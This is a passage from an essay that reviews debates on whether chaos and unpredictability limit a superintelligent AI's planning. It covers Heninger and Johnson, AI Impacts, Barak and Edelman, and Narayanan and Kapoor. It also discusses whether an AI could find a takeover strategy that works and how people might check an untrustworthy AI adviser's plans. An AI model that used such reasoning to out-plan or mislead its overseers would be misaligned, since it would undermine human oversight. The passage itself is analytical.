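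An intelligent planner can gather more information, for example by sending out scouts, but an optimal policy already includes the best use of the scouts it has. Inventing a new sensor changes the problem, possibly into one that is easier to solve.

### Chaos and control

Several essays that argue for limits on powerful AI are about missing information, though readers might take them to be about computation. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) assume a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, which sets aside the complexity theorems, and they cite none of the planning results. They argue from chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. For instance, detailed weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

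AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through a smaller case. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about 5. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 244 million to a couple of centimetres, about the size of the disks. Measuring the ball's starting position a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only eight or nine bounces. Added computing power helps similarly little when the computation required grows exponentially, which may be one reason people confuse the two limits.

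Heninger and Johnson grant that performance well above human level is possible on many tasks. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to sort tasks: people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, machines play chess far better than people, and nobody can plan many bounces ahead in pinball. Even at pinball, a machine could win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

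The replies mainly argue that a planner can succeed without precise predictions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that a double pendulum is chaotic when left alone, but that rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the more a planner can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Another, in a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expects a capable system to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. Goldberg's gripper works this way, orienting a part without determining its initial orientation.

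*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if unpredictability made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan effectively either. The question is how much usable regularity people have yet to discover, and chaos theory doesn't settle it. This seems right, but the examples of control, a pendulum and a metal part held by a gripper, are easier than a war because neither object resists. An enemy will resist being controlled, and will look for the plans that work only if he behaves as expected.

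### Long-term strategy

The most developed argument that intelligence matters less in strategy is Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). It compares a company run by an AI with one run by a human who has AI advisers and engineers. They expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any, because events become less predictable the further ahead one looks, until even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. Like Heninger and Johnson, they argue from unpredictability and don't cite the planning theorems.

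Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations as evidence that cognitive skill matters less in jobs with longer horizons. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2. AI Impacts offers another explanation, that companies and voters may trade some intelligence for qualities such as charisma. It also notes that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation can take a lot of skill. It concludes that the argument shows that a superhuman strategist's advantage is smaller than one might expect, but does not show that it is close to zero.

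A simpler objection, from a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI would need only one elaborate strategy that works, so the burden is on Barak and Edelman to show that none does. Worst-case theorems have the same weakness when used to argue for safety. They guarantee that every fast planner fails on some problems, but an attacker can look for a problem it can solve.

Barak and Edelman also think that learning long-term strategy by trial and error takes a lot of computation, because the useful feedback can shrink exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5% of 50-step attempts avoid them all. Better methods can reduce the computation needed, unlike the limits from chaos. They made an exception for games, in which a program can return to an earlier position and try again. Programs have since learned to win long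 games with hidden information too, though they still practised on a simulator.

One of their assumptions is that people could check an AI adviser's reasoning, because checking is generally easier than solving. This is less obvious when the state is hidden, because a good policy can be far too large to read. Aaronson notes, however, that PSPACE equals the class of problems with interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power asks random questions of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. In principle, an AI could use such a proof to convince people that a plan with a given chance of success exists, without showing them the whole plan. The proof would apply only to the model of the war that they and the AI had agreed on, and would not help if that model were wrong.

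Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a superintelligent species. In a passage quoted by a reader on AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. Tests against human experts, unlike planning theorems, can settle this disagreement. The tests need care, since Narayanan and Kapoor earlier found major methodological flaws in research on predicting civil wars, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast page.
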